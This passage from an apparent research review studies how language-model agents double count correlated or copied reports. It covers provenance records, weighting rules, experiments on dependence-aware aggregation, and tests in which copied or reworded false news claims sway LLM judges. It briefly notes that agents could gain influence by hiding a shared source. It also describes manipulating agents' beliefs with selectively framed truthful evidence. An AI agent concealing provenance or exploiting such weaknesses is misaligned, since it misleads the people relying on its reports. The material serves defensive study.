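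With a similarity threshold that Bara chose on separate data, the method wrongly merged 62% of pairs of reports that came from different memos but sounded alike, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs that came from the same memo but sounded different. No other threshold brought both error rates below 85%. Rewording the reports on a single memo also lowered coverage by 12.5 percentage points, although the estimates and evidence were unchanged.

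But the near-zero effect of the number of memos is weak evidence about text comparison in general. The program that supplied the wording never saw the agents' estimates or original explanations, so its text could hardly contain a trace of the source. Real summaries quote figures, names and dates, and two summaries that contain the same unusual typing error probably have a common source. Bara presents the design as a stress test. It proves that wording can badly mislead this method, but not how often it does in practice.

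### What provenance records can certify

The alternative is to attach a *provenance record* to each report, listing its sources. In the bank's case, the records would show that two workers opened the same credit-rating report. A detailed record can also show that an agent wrote a report using only reports the lead already has. If the agent added nothing of its own, the lead should not change its belief.

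Sometimes a record of sources is enough for an exact calculation. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, consider arguments that share uncertain premises. Suppose two arguments for default both rely on the credit-rating report, which is sound with probability 90%, and each also needs a separate premise that holds with probability 80%. Each argument then holds with probability 72%. If the arguments were independent, at least one would hold with probability 92%. Given the shared premise, the correct figure is

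$$0.72 + 0.72 - \frac{0.72 \times 0.72}{0.9} = 0.864.$$

Dividing by 0.9 makes the shared premise count only once. With three or more arguments, pairwise overlaps aren't enough to do this, and the program needs the identity of each premise.

Most evidence is less tidy, and Bara lists several things that provenance records can't establish:

- *That sources are independent.* Two documents can share a cause that nobody recorded. A rating agency normally reads a firm's accounts, so even the bank's two documents may repeat one false figure from the firm's management.
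- *How strongly reports depend on each other.* The formula that knew about the shared memo but assumed independent reading errors was still overconfident.
- *That an agent added nothing.* A model that rewords a report may correct or supplement it from what it learned in training, and the record of opened files won't show this.
- *That the record is honest, or the source correct.* If independent reports get more weight, an agent gains influence by hiding a shared source.

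Some sources are also confidential, so a journalist may want to show that two reports have separate sources without naming either source. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs could do this, but leaves the design to future work.

### Repeated answers and different models

An agent system can produce many reports without any document by asking one model the same question many times. Zou and Liu (2026) tested this with statistical predictions in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* They described a dataset to a model and asked how strongly each feature affects the outcome, such as how much a house's age affects its price. For each effect, the model gave a best guess and a standard deviation.

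Zou and Liu collected 20 answers per dataset from Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite and combined them as if they were independent. As the number of answers rose from 1 to 20, the coverage of the 90% intervals fell from 76% to 10% on a diabetes dataset and from 42% to 0% on a partly synthetic dataset of California house prices. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. They attribute these results to a bias that the answers share. Averaging removes the random variation between answers but not the bias, so the interval keeps shrinking around a wrong value and coverage tends to zero.

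Switching to another company's model or rewording the question made little difference to the errors. Zou and Liu also questioned Anthropic's claude-opus-4-7, and its errors had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with those of the Google model. Between rewordings, the correlations were 0.92 to 0.99. These figures aren't directly comparable with Bara's 0.719, because they measure how similar the pattern of errors is across a dataset's features.

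Much of the shared error on the California data came from the models misreading the task. They were asked for the effect of each feature with the others held fixed, but tended to give the effect of each feature alone. More bedrooms usually mean a higher price, but among houses with the same floor area they may not. When Zou and Liu removed this component of the error, the correlations between different models fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. In another test, with coefficients drawn at random, the correlations stayed at 0.96 or above. That is less surprising, since random coefficients contradict whatever the feature names suggest, and models that interpret the names the same way will make the same errors.

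The study did not compare two frontier models, and only one of its two main models was a frontier model. Still, it gives a bank little reason to treat reports from two vendors' models as independent.

A different type of program may add more. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, combined four conventional classifiers with four differently prompted versions of the language model DeepSeek V4-Pro to detect attacks in network traffic. The classifiers raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of harmless cases, compared with 12% to 31% for the language model. A weighted combination missed 29.6% of attacks, while the most accurate classifier missed 34.5%. But the combination raised many more false alarms and was slightly less accurate overall.

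### When adding log-odds beats averaging

Wang also reports a result that seems to contradict Bara's. Adding log-odds as if the predictions were independent gave better calibration than averaging the probabilities. The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 0.130 with adding and 0.161 with averaging, and the mean squared error of the probabilities was 0.037 and 0.054, respectively. Wang does not name the dataset behind this comparison, and the paper's main experiments use conventional classifiers, not language models.

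Averaging also introduces an error, because it doesn't increase confidence when independent sources agree. In Wang's main experiments, each classifier saw a different selection of the features, so each probably had some evidence that others lacked. Their predictions were still highly correlated, at 0.96 to 0.98, but accurate classifiers agree largely because they are right, so the relevant correlation is the one that remains once the true answer is known.

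The effective number shows which mistake is larger. For $n$ reports, unit weights count $n$ reports' worth of evidence, and weights that sum to one count a single report's worth. The correct amount is $m_{\text{eff}}$, and unit weights come closer to it only if

$$\rho < \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The correlation has to be below 0.33 for two reports, 0.17 for five, and 0.03 for 32. In Bara's experiment, it was 0.81. Treating Bara's 32 reports as one would have discarded less than a fifth of their evidence. Treating 16 reports on 16 different memos as one would have discarded fifteen sixteenths of theirs.

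Tammet and colleagues show that averaging probabilities is also exactly right when only one of the reports applies and nobody knows which. For example, two workers may have looked up different firms with the same name.

Evidence from language models points in the opposite direction to Wang's result. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined forecasts from pairs of language models, using weights learned from earlier questions. Weighted averages of probabilities were at least as well calibrated as a benchmark forecast for 69% of 1,121 pairs, compared with only 26% for weighted sums of log-odds. The weights could fall below one, so unit weights alone can't explain the poor result for log-odds.

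## Language models told how reports depend on each other

In Bara's experiment, a language model wrote the reports and a formula combined them. Shao and colleagues instead had a program write the reports and asked language models to combine them into one probability. The prompt stated exactly how the reports depended on each other, so each case had a single correct answer. The experiment could therefore test whether models double count even when they are told about the shared source.

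### Two sources and six reports

In every case, the language model must judge whether a hidden state is 1 or 0. The prior probability of 1 is 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each issue three reports, and each report has a 65% chance of being correct.

In the bank's terms, a source is like a document and a report is like one worker's reading of it. The document may be wrong about the firm, and the worker may misread the document. Shao and colleagues varied the balance between these two errors while keeping the 65% fixed. *Dependence* here means the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

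| Dependence | Source is right | Report misstates its source | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Correct probability of yes if all six say yes (prior 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.000 | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 | 89.2% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 | 82.9% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.000 | 77.5% |

When the dependence is 0, the documents are never wrong, so every error is a worker's own misreading and the six reports are independent. When it is 1, workers never misread their documents, so three workers who share a wrong document are all wrong.

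Suppose the prior is 50% and all six reports say yes. A report that is correct 65% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or 1.857. Six independent reports multiply the odds by 1.857⁶, about 41, so the probability of yes is 97.6%. If reports from the same source are fully dependent, the second and third from each source repeat the first. The odds are then 1.857², or 3.45, and the probability is 77.5%.

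In between, one has to allow for both possibilities, that the source is right and that it is wrong. Let $a$ be the probability that the source is right and $e$ the probability that a report misstates it. Three reports that all say yes then have a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{a(1-e)^3+(1-a)e^3}{(1-a)(1-e)^3+a\,e^3}.$$

At a dependence of 0.3, the likelihood ratio for three agreeing reports is 0.387/0.135, or 2.87. Dividing the logarithm of 2.87 by the logarithm of 1.857, the ratio for one report, gives 1.702, so the three reports are worth 1.702 independent ones. The effective-number formula, which assumes normally distributed errors, would give 1.875. Whatever the dependence, unit weights count the three reports as 3, and a rule that counts each source once counts them as 1.

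The later reports add little. At a dependence of 0.6, the second report is worth 0.24 of an independent one and the third only 0.03. Even an unlimited number of agreeing reports would be worth only 1.28 independent ones. Once two readers agree, it is fairly clear what the document says, and further readings can't show whether the document is right.

When three reports from the same source split two to one, together they count as exactly one report at any dependence below 1, because a yes and a no from the same source cancel out.

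No single weight per report makes the log-linear rule correct for both agreeing and split sources. At a dependence of 0.3, a weight of 0.567 makes three agreeing reports worth the correct 1.702, but it makes a split source worth 0.567 instead of 1. One weight was enough in Bara's experiment, where errors were roughly normal. Here the correct log-odds are still a sum over the two sources, but not over the reports from one source.

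### How the models weighted reports that agree

Four commercial models each answered 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence. They were Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. The prompt listed the six reports with their sources, and gave the prior, the 65%, the dependence and both error rates. Two older models with public weights, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, answered the same cases with an extra instruction not to show their reasoning.

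Shao and colleagues recovered each model's weights by fitting its answers to the formula

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}\approx\alpha\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\log\frac{r}{1-r}\,\big(w_3U+w_2S\big),$$

where $q$ is the model's answer, $\pi$ is the prior and $r$ is 0.65. $U$ is the number of sources whose three reports all say yes, minus the number whose reports all say no. $S$ is the same difference for sources that split two to one. The correct answer fits this formula exactly, with $\alpha$ and $w_2$ equal to 1 and $w_3$ as in the top row of the next table.

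| Weight of three agreeing reports | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.997 | 1.700 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.275 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.908 | 2.640 | 2.177 | 2.914 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.788 | 0.672 | 0.782 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.062 | 2.985 | 2.870 | 3.377 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.541 | 3.228 | 3.188 | 5.512 |

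Opus and Sol did not double count. Of their 5,952 answers, only three missed the correct probability by more than 0.001.

Haiku double counted. At full dependence, it gave three identical reports a combined weight of 2.914 instead of 1, almost as if they were independent. If all six reports say yes, weights of this size produce a probability of about 97% instead of the correct 77.5%. Part of the excess is a general overreaction, since Haiku also gave independent reports 30% too much weight. But that overreaction alone would raise the weight at full dependence only to 1.3. Qwen and Gemma overweighted the reports even more.

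These weights are averages, and Haiku's individual answers varied a lot. At full dependence, 418 of its 744 answers were exactly right. However, in 330 of the 744 cases the two sources contradict each other, so the correct answer is just the prior, which is easier to get right.

At a dependence of 0.6, Haiku gave agreeing sources a weight of 2.18 and split sources a weight of 0.73. The ratio is almost exactly three to one, the same as under a rule that weights every report equally. The correct ratio is 1.27 to one. Haiku therefore overweighted agreeing sources and underweighted split ones.

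Luna instead gave the reports too little weight. Just over half of its answers repeated the prior, and on average it gave three agreeing reports less weight than it should have given one. A bank that used Luna as its lead agent would get underconfident answers, regardless of what the worker agents had read.

So full disclosure prevented double counting in the two strongest models but not in Haiku, Qwen or Gemma. A related preregistered test examined whether the four commercial models change the relative weights of agreeing and split sources as dependence rises. The average adjustment across the four was clearly positive, but most of it came from Opus and Sol, and the individual results for Haiku and Luna were too uncertain to show any adjustment.

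The experiment also tests the log-linear claim more directly than the earlier cases. Opus and Sol fit the formula almost perfectly, with a typical gap of at most 0.008 on the natural log-odds scale, where one report is worth 0.62. But the correct answer is itself log-linear, so any model that calculates correctly will fit the formula. Their good fit is no evidence that they would add up log-odds when reading ordinary prose. The log-linear rule is at best a rough description of Haiku and Luna. Even after averaging over similar cases, Haiku's answers missed the best-fitting formula by 0.28 to 0.49, and Luna's by as much as 0.81.

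The models differed in how they could reason as well as in size. Opus and Sol could reason before they answered. Haiku ran with its thinking mode off, though it could write out its working in the reply. Luna's replies averaged 18 tokens, which leaves room for little more than the answer. In a follow-up on 998 cases, the researchers told the commercial models not to show their reasoning. Haiku's replies shrank from 189 tokens to 15 on average, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75. Sol, which could still use hidden reasoning, gave the exact answer in 996 cases. A lead agent that can do the calculation may therefore still double count if the system requires a quick reply.

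### Counting each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested one version of this instruction, which told models to use only the earliest report from each source, treat it as correct with a probability of 65%, and ignore the other two. Each model answered the same 2,976 cases with and without the instruction.

The rule is exact when reports are fully dependent, but it discards evidence when they are less dependent. Suppose that the reports are independent and the prior is 50%. One source says yes three times, and the other says no first and then yes twice. The rule keeps one yes and one no, which gives 50%. Using all six reports, five yeses and one no, gives 92%.

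The researchers scored answers by their squared distance from the correct probability. A model that follows the rule perfectly has an average squared error of 0.0441 at a dependence of 0, which corresponds to a typical miss of 21 percentage points. The error falls to 0.0230 at a dependence of 0.3, 0.0123 at 0.6 and zero at full dependence. The next table shows how much the instruction improved each model's score. Negative numbers mean the instruction moved the answers away from the correct probability.

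| Model | Answers that matched the rule, of 2,976 | Improvement at dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,976 | −0.0440 | −0.0228 | −0.0123 | 0.0000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,976 | −0.0441 | −0.0230 | −0.0123 | 0.0000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2,805 | −0.0295 | −0.0066 | +0.0095 | +0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 686 | +0.0140 | +0.0022 | +0.0047 | +0.0030 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 169 | +0.0030 | +0.0047 | +0.0299 | +0.0778 |
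| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | −0.0255 | −0.0008 | +0.0125 | +0.0429 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction every time and lost accuracy at every level of dependence except full dependence. At a dependence of 0, a bank that acted on their yes-or-no verdicts would make 7 more wrong decisions per hundred cases than it would without the instruction.

Luna hardly followed the rule. Most of its 686 matches are cases in which the rule's answer equals the prior, which Luna tends to repeat anyway. In the 1,639 cases where the two differ, Luna gave the rule's answer four times. It still improved at a dependence of 0, but at the other levels its improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

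Obedience and accuracy separate because they compare the answer with different things. Let $q$ be the model's answer under the instruction, $f$ the rule's answer and $b$ the correct probability. Then

$$E[(q-b)^2]=E[(f-b)^2]+E[(q-f)^2]+2E[(q-f)(f-b)].$$

The right-hand side consists of the rule's own error, the size of the model's departures from the rule, and a term that is negative when those departures lead towards the truth. If the model follows the rule exactly, only the rule's error remains. The instruction then reduces the model's error if it was previously larger than the rule's, and increases it if it was smaller.

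Opus and Sol had almost no error without the instruction, so following it could only make them less accurate. Haiku's error without the instruction rose with dependence, from 0.0139 to 0.0312, while the rule's error fell from 0.0441 to zero. The two errors cross at a dependence level between 0.3 and 0.6, where the instruction changes from harmful to helpful.

For Luna at a dependence of 0, the error without the instruction was 0.0789. Following the instructed rule exactly would have cut it to 0.0441. Luna's departures from the rule added 0.0341, but they pointed towards the truth often enough to subtract 0.0134, so its error with the instruction was 0.0648. The instruction may have helped partly by making Luna use the reports at all. Across all dependence levels, the number of answers that repeated the prior fell from 1,578 to 1,266.

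At a dependence of 0, Opus and Sol followed the instruction best and lost the most, while Luna followed it worst and was the only one of the four models to gain. A designer who tests only whether a model follows the instruction would therefore rank the four in the wrong order at that dependence.

Much of the harm comes from taking only the earliest report from each source. Taking the majority of each source's three reports and counting it as one report would give an average error of 0.0188 at a dependence of 0, less than half the error from taking the earliest. At a dependence of 0.3, the majority rule's error would be 0.0052, compared with 0.0092 for unit weights. Shao and colleagues calculated these figures but did not test a majority instruction on the models.

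They did test a gentler note, with a statement that copies add nothing and a warning against both overcounting and undercounting. The note never worsened a commercial model's score by more than 0.0002, but it also helped little. It improved Haiku's score at full dependence by 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the instruction to count once. Grouping the reports under source headings barely changed the four commercial models' average, but it roughly doubled Gemma's error at full dependence.

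### People who know about the overlap

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) showed in a laboratory experiment that people also double count when they know how reports overlap. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. Three intermediaries each averaged A's estimate with a different one of the other three. Participants saw A's estimate and the three averages.

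In an example from Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 draft, four computers estimate 12, 9, 10 and 0. The participant sees 12 from computer A and 10.5, 11 and 6 from intermediaries, which each average A's estimate with one of the others. The participant can use A's estimate to recover the rest. B's, for example, is 2 × 10.5 − 12, or 9. The best answer is the average of the four original estimates, 7.75. Averaging the four visible numbers instead gives 9.88, because A's estimate then has a weight of 62.5% rather than 25%. A careful participant makes the same correction as a tracker in a sensor network that subtracts what it has already counted.

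Enke and Zimmermann told participants all of this. Their published instructions show a diagram of who passes what to whom, followed by a worked example. Participants had to calculate two intermediaries' reports correctly before they could start, and the researchers excluded people who clearly did not understand the experiment.

Neglect of the overlap can be scored on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. Enke and Zimmermann report a median score of 0.68 for the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 for another 47 who received the four original estimates. Tripling the payments left the median for overlapping reports almost unchanged, at 0.65, and people did not improve over the ten tasks. When the researchers divided people into two types, about 17% were close to the correct answer, and the other 83% had an average score of 0.79.

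Most people could do the arithmetic. When the intermediaries multiplied single estimates by 1.5 instead of mixing in A's estimate, the median error was zero. People had trouble noticing the overlap or thinking it through. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do lowered the median from 0.68 to 0.09, and advice to work out the average of the computers' estimates lowered it to 0.00. In a simpler version of the task, the median was zero without a hint.

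On a scale where 0 is the correct weight and 1 is unit weights, Haiku scores 0.72, 0.52 and 0.96 as dependence rises from 0.3 to 1. The comparison with people is loose, because these scores include Haiku's general overreaction and people were estimating a quantity instead of a probability. Still, Haiku resembles the typical participant, and Opus and Sol resemble the careful minority.

The hints that worked for people directed their attention to the structure of the problem and left them to find the right answer, whereas the instruction to count once replaces the calculation with a cruder one. Shao and colleagues' note is closer to the human hints, but it barely helped Haiku. Perhaps the prompt already contained everything in the note, and Haiku lacked only the calculation.

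### When nobody states the dependence

The main limit of the experiment is that Shao and colleagues' prompt included information that real summaries rarely contain. It named the source of every report and gave the correlation between reports to two decimal places. The bank's lead has neither, and even with a list of its workers' sources, it could not determine how strongly their reports depend on each other.

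Opus and Sol can therefore use a correct description of the dependence, but their success doesn't show that they would notice a shared source by themselves. The reports were also single sentences with a known reliability, whereas a lead agent that reads real summaries has to judge how reliable each one is before weighing them.

A follow-up removed part of the help. The researchers withheld the error rates and the correlation, and described the dependence only as low, moderate, high or very high. The prompt still gave the source of every report and the 65%. Opus and Sol no longer matched the exact probability in most cases, but their average weights stayed close to the correct ones:

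| Weight of three agreeing reports, dependence described in words | Moderate (0.3) | High (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.857 | 1.358 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.714 | 1.234 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.279 | 2.204 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.303 | 0.273 |

The researchers added this exploratory test after seeing the main results. It suggests that a strong lead agent may not need an exact correlation, as long as it is told which reports share a source and roughly how much that matters.

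Designers can also test whether an instruction helps when they don't know how the reports depend on each other. They run the model with and without the instruction on cases with known outcomes and compare the *Brier scores*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Shao and colleagues show that the instruction changes this score, on average, by as much as it changes the distance from the correct probability. Outcomes are noisy, so this method needs more cases than their experiment did. A bank has plenty of past loans to use, but it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the wording of the prompt.

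## Copied and reworded reports

Shao and colleagues told their models how strongly the reports depended on each other. Agents that search the web or read other agents' summaries seldom get this information, although overlap is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. In a labelled sample, most matches were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses thoroughly reworded articles.

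Repeated reports can mislead an agent in two ways. The agent may count each copy as separate evidence, as the log-linear rule does with unit weights, or it may overlook other evidence among the copies. Both errors can produce the same answer. Suppose the odds of default start at even, and three workers pass on the same credit-rating report, which favors default 4:1. A fourth worker finds a guarantee from the firm's parent company, which is worth 16:1 against default. Counting the report and the guarantee once each gives odds of 1:4 for default. An agent that counts the report three times gets 4:1, and so does an agent that counts it once but overlooks the guarantee.

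| What the lead does | Odds of default | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the rating report once and the guarantee once | 4:16 | 20% |
| Counts all three copies in full, and the guarantee | 64:16 | 80% |
| Counts the rating report once and overlooks the guarantee | 4:1 | 80% |

An experiment can distinguish the two explanations by repeating text that favours neither answer. Such text can draw the agent's attention away from the guarantee, but counting it several times doesn't favour either answer. An experiment can also split one text into several reports, which gives the agent more reports to count without making its context much longer.

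### One news report and its reprints

Metales and colleagues asked four language models, which they call judges, whether claims about invented people were true. The judges couldn't know the answers, and without a report they accepted at most 1% of the claims. Each claim then came with one, three, five or ten identical reports, each under the name of a different invented outlet. Some versions used three differently worded reports instead. Others added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and so counted as a single source. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted.

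| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 rewordings | 3 copies, with note | 10 copies, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 34% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 97% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so a high percentage doesn't by itself show bad judgement. A judge that counts the wire story once should accept as many claims after three copies as after one report, so a rise indicates double counting. Llama and phi4 clearly failed this test. Gemini Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, which left little room for a rise. Gemini Pro's increase from 64% to 76% was too small to distinguish from chance.

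Gemini Pro responded much more to rewording, accepting every claim that came with three differently worded reports. Different wording is reasonable evidence of separate sources if copying is usually verbatim, but it is poor evidence once a language model can reword a report in seconds. Llama, by contrast, accepted fewer claims with rewordings than with exact copies.

The note had no significant effect on Llama or phi4, some effect on Gemini Flash with three copies, and a strong effect on it with ten. Gemini Pro accepted none of the claims when it saw the note, although it had accepted 64% of them after a single unlabelled report. If it had counted the copies as one report, it would have accepted about 64% again. It apparently read the note as a warning about the claim, and it rejected true claims too. When Metales and colleagues let it answer "unsure", it answered that way for every claim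 with the note, so the forced choice between true and false exaggerates how firmly it disbelieved them.

A table listing each report's original source, with no instruction, worked about as well as the note for Gemini Pro (1% accepted) and better than the note for Flash (49%) and Llama (42%), but phi4 ignored it. When the note identified the three reports as rewordings, Gemini Pro still accepted 36%, and Flash accepted 97%. A note can therefore fail in two ways, since some judges ignore it and others discount the evidence too much.

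The fall between three and ten copies doesn't fit a log-linear rule with unit weights or any other fixed positive weights, because under such a rule another supporting report never makes a claim less credible. Part of phi4's fall comes from answers that hit a length limit before reaching a verdict. Without them, its acceptance at ten copies would be 61% instead of 50%. To check the effect of prompt length, Metales and colleagues placed three copies among seven reports on other claims. phi4's acceptance was still 93%, so a long prompt alone doesn't explain its fall. Llama's acceptance, however, dropped to 40%, about the same as with ten copies.

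Ten identical articles may simply look suspicious. In a related test, phi4 accepted only 55% of the claims when three identical reports carried the names Reuters, AP and BBC News, compared with 90% when they carried invented names. Three rival agencies would be unlikely to publish the same text independently.

All four judges are older than the commercial models in Shao and colleagues' experiment, and they gave verdicts instead of probabilities. The results show that repetition changes verdicts, but not how much weight the judges gave each copy.

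### Removing copies before the judge reads them

Instead of relying on the judge, designers can delete copies first. Metales and colleagues simulated a news stream in which a false claim arrived as one original report and ten copies. When the judge saw only the earliest report from each group of detected copies, the share of copied lies it accepted fell from 57% to 33% for phi4 and from 63% to 47% for Gemini Pro. The share of truths it accepted fell by at most 4.2 percentage points on average.

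The main difficulty is finding the copies. A standard comparison of overlapping phrases recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three language models had reworded. Even at 92%, the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A missed copy looks like a second source, so a rule that accepts any claim with two apparent sources would accept more than half of the lies that had been copied ten times.

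Bara's proof that a lead can't in general identify copies from the reports alone still applies, but names and figures often reveal a copy. Metales and colleagues therefore measured how many of the names, numbers and quotations in a later article were missing from the earlier one. This test caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent articles. It caught only 17% of pairs in which real outlets had drawn on the same source, because journalists usually add their own details.

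They also inserted false claims into real articles and had phi4 reword them. With the new test, phi4 as judge accepted 14% of these claims instead of 67%. It accepted 34% when the rewriter also invented details to make each article look like original reporting. Neither test helps when two outlets agree on a lie without copying each other.

### Eight copies in one agent's inbox

The news judges had no other evidence about the claim, so the copies had little to crowd out. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026) studied puzzles in which other evidence decides the answer. All the agents in a group have some evidence in common, but each decisive fact starts with only one agent. In their example, a patient's chart suggests a heart attack, but three test results, each held by a different agent, together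 point to a tear in the aorta.

Most of their experiments involve groups, but one tests a single agent without any discussion. The agent starts with the shared evidence and receives an inbox that contains every decisive fact once and repeats each piece of shared evidence up to eight times, so the copies add no new information. The inbox contains no other agent's answer, so the agent can't simply follow a majority.

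| Task | Model | Correct without the repetition | Correct with eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench (multiple choice) | Qwen3-8B | 78% | 70% |
| HiddenBench (multiple choice) | Olmo-3-7B | 67% | 44% |
| Navigation puzzles | Qwen3-8B | 75% | 25% |
| Navigation puzzles | Olmo-3-7B | 54% | 9% |

Accuracy fell in all four settings even though the decisive facts were still in the inbox. In HiddenBench the shared evidence favours a wrong answer, so either explanation could account for the fall, as in the example of the guarantee. Crowding seems more likely in the navigation puzzles, because the agent has to work out which landmark a series of roads leads to, and mentioning a road eight times doesn't change where it leads. Adding copies also made the inbox longer, so some of the harm may come from length instead of repetition.

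### Counting and crowding

Siboni and colleagues have better evidence of crowding from two versions of the navigation puzzles. The shared roads lead to a wrong landmark in one version and to no landmark in the other, where counting them repeatedly shouldn't favour any answer. The researchers ran groups of 16 agents on both versions. The agents received either each fact they lacked once per round or every copy that other agents had sent.

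| Shared roads lead to | Model | Correct with each missing fact once | Correct with all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong landmark | Qwen3-8B | 87% | 1% |
| A wrong landmark | Olmo-3-7B | 76% | 0% |
| No landmark | Qwen3-8B | 84% | 34% |
| No landmark | Olmo-3-7B | 74% | 13% |

Counting doesn't explain why the copies did great harm even when they favoured no landmark. They did more harm when they favoured a wrong one, so counting may have added to the effect. These were exploratory runs, and discussion among the agents could have amplified small errors.

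Copies can also displace evidence before a model reads anything. When Siboni and colleagues limited the size of the inbox and filled it at random from all the copies in circulation, an agent received only 2% to 6% of the facts it lacked in a given round. When the selection removed copies, the agent received 71% to 83% in the same space. A bank whose lead sees only the top ten search results would have this problem if eight of them were reprints of one rating report.

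The clearest evidence that models count records comes from Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. They gave a model four 40-word passages from one document, either as one record or as four. The words and their order stayed the same. Dividing the text into four records raised the relative probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, across four small models and two sets of contested questions. Merging passages from four different sources into one record lowered the relative probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points.

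Extra headings and separators don't explain this. In a control, both versions had six slots, the same labels and the same total length, and differed only in the number of filled slots. The effect went in the same direction in all 16 comparisons. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, dividing the text into four records moved the model more than expanding it from 40 words to 160 did. The models responded to the number of records rather than the number of sources. But in a further test with invented product reviews, some models moved in the opposite direction.

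Metales and colleagues' results also suggest that judges counted apparent sources, at least the two smaller judges, Llama and phi4. Llama accepted 71% of the claims when three copies came from three outlets, but none when all three came from one. For phi4, the share fell from 90% to 62%. The amount of repeated text was about the same in both cases. Gemini Pro accepted similar shares in each.

Both explanations have support, but only counting fits the log-linear model, as weights that are too large. Crowding doesn't fit because, with fixed weights, the guarantee has the same effect however many copies of the rating report arrive. Giving each copy less weight corrects the counting but doesn't help a lead that has overlooked the guarantee. If the system can find the copies, deleting them deals with both problems.

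### Repetition without much effect

In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked language models 1,900 questions about fictional events and supplied up to five documents that each supported the answer. Exact copies and rewordings of one document didn't significantly improve accuracy, but documents from different genres, such as a news report and a blog post about the same event, improved it by 17% to 47%.

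This result is compatible with both explanations. The documents didn't contradict each other, so the model only had to find the answer in the text, and the copies had no conflicting evidence to outweigh. Counting a document five times could make the model more certain of that answer without changing it, and measuring accuracy alone wouldn't detect this. Ross and colleagues contrast their study with earlier work by Schuster and colleagues, in which sources disagreed and repeating one source's statement did sway the models.

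According to Siboni and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models count a restated copy as a fraction of a new observation unless the prompt tells them otherwise. This is better than giving every report a weight of one, but an exact copy should count for nothing. Shao and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues also found that telling models about sources can reduce the effect of documents that are not copies by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale.

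Kawada and Kellis (2026) also conclude in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. They found that the effect of repeated evidence depends on the state of the model that receives it. Models also adopted a wrong answer from outside more often when they already found it plausible. A lead that leans towards default may therefore respond more strongly to a mistaken prediction of default than an undecided lead.

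### A judge that could read the originals

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of agents, or a judge above them, would correct a shared mistake. They used 1,090 rumours from six news events. For each rumour, five agents built on the same model separately read one feed of social media posts, wrote reports, and then decided whether the feed supported the rumour. The posts were accurate, but no single post established the rumour.

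A majority of the five agents accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Their agreement added little, because all five had interpreted the same posts. If each agent accepted 70% of rumours independently of the others, a majority would accept 84%. The actual rates are close to those of single agents, which averaged 70% to 74%, as one would expect if the five mostly accept or reject the same rumours.

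Hu and colleagues then replaced the vote with a judge, another language model that saw the original feed and all five reports. It still accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours. In one case, the posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and gave a count of 13 people, but didn't establish that all 13 were hostages. Three of the five agents concluded there were 13 hostages, and the judge agreed. But the judge sometimes overruled the agents, as when it rejected a claim about a gunman in Ottawa that four of the five had accepted.

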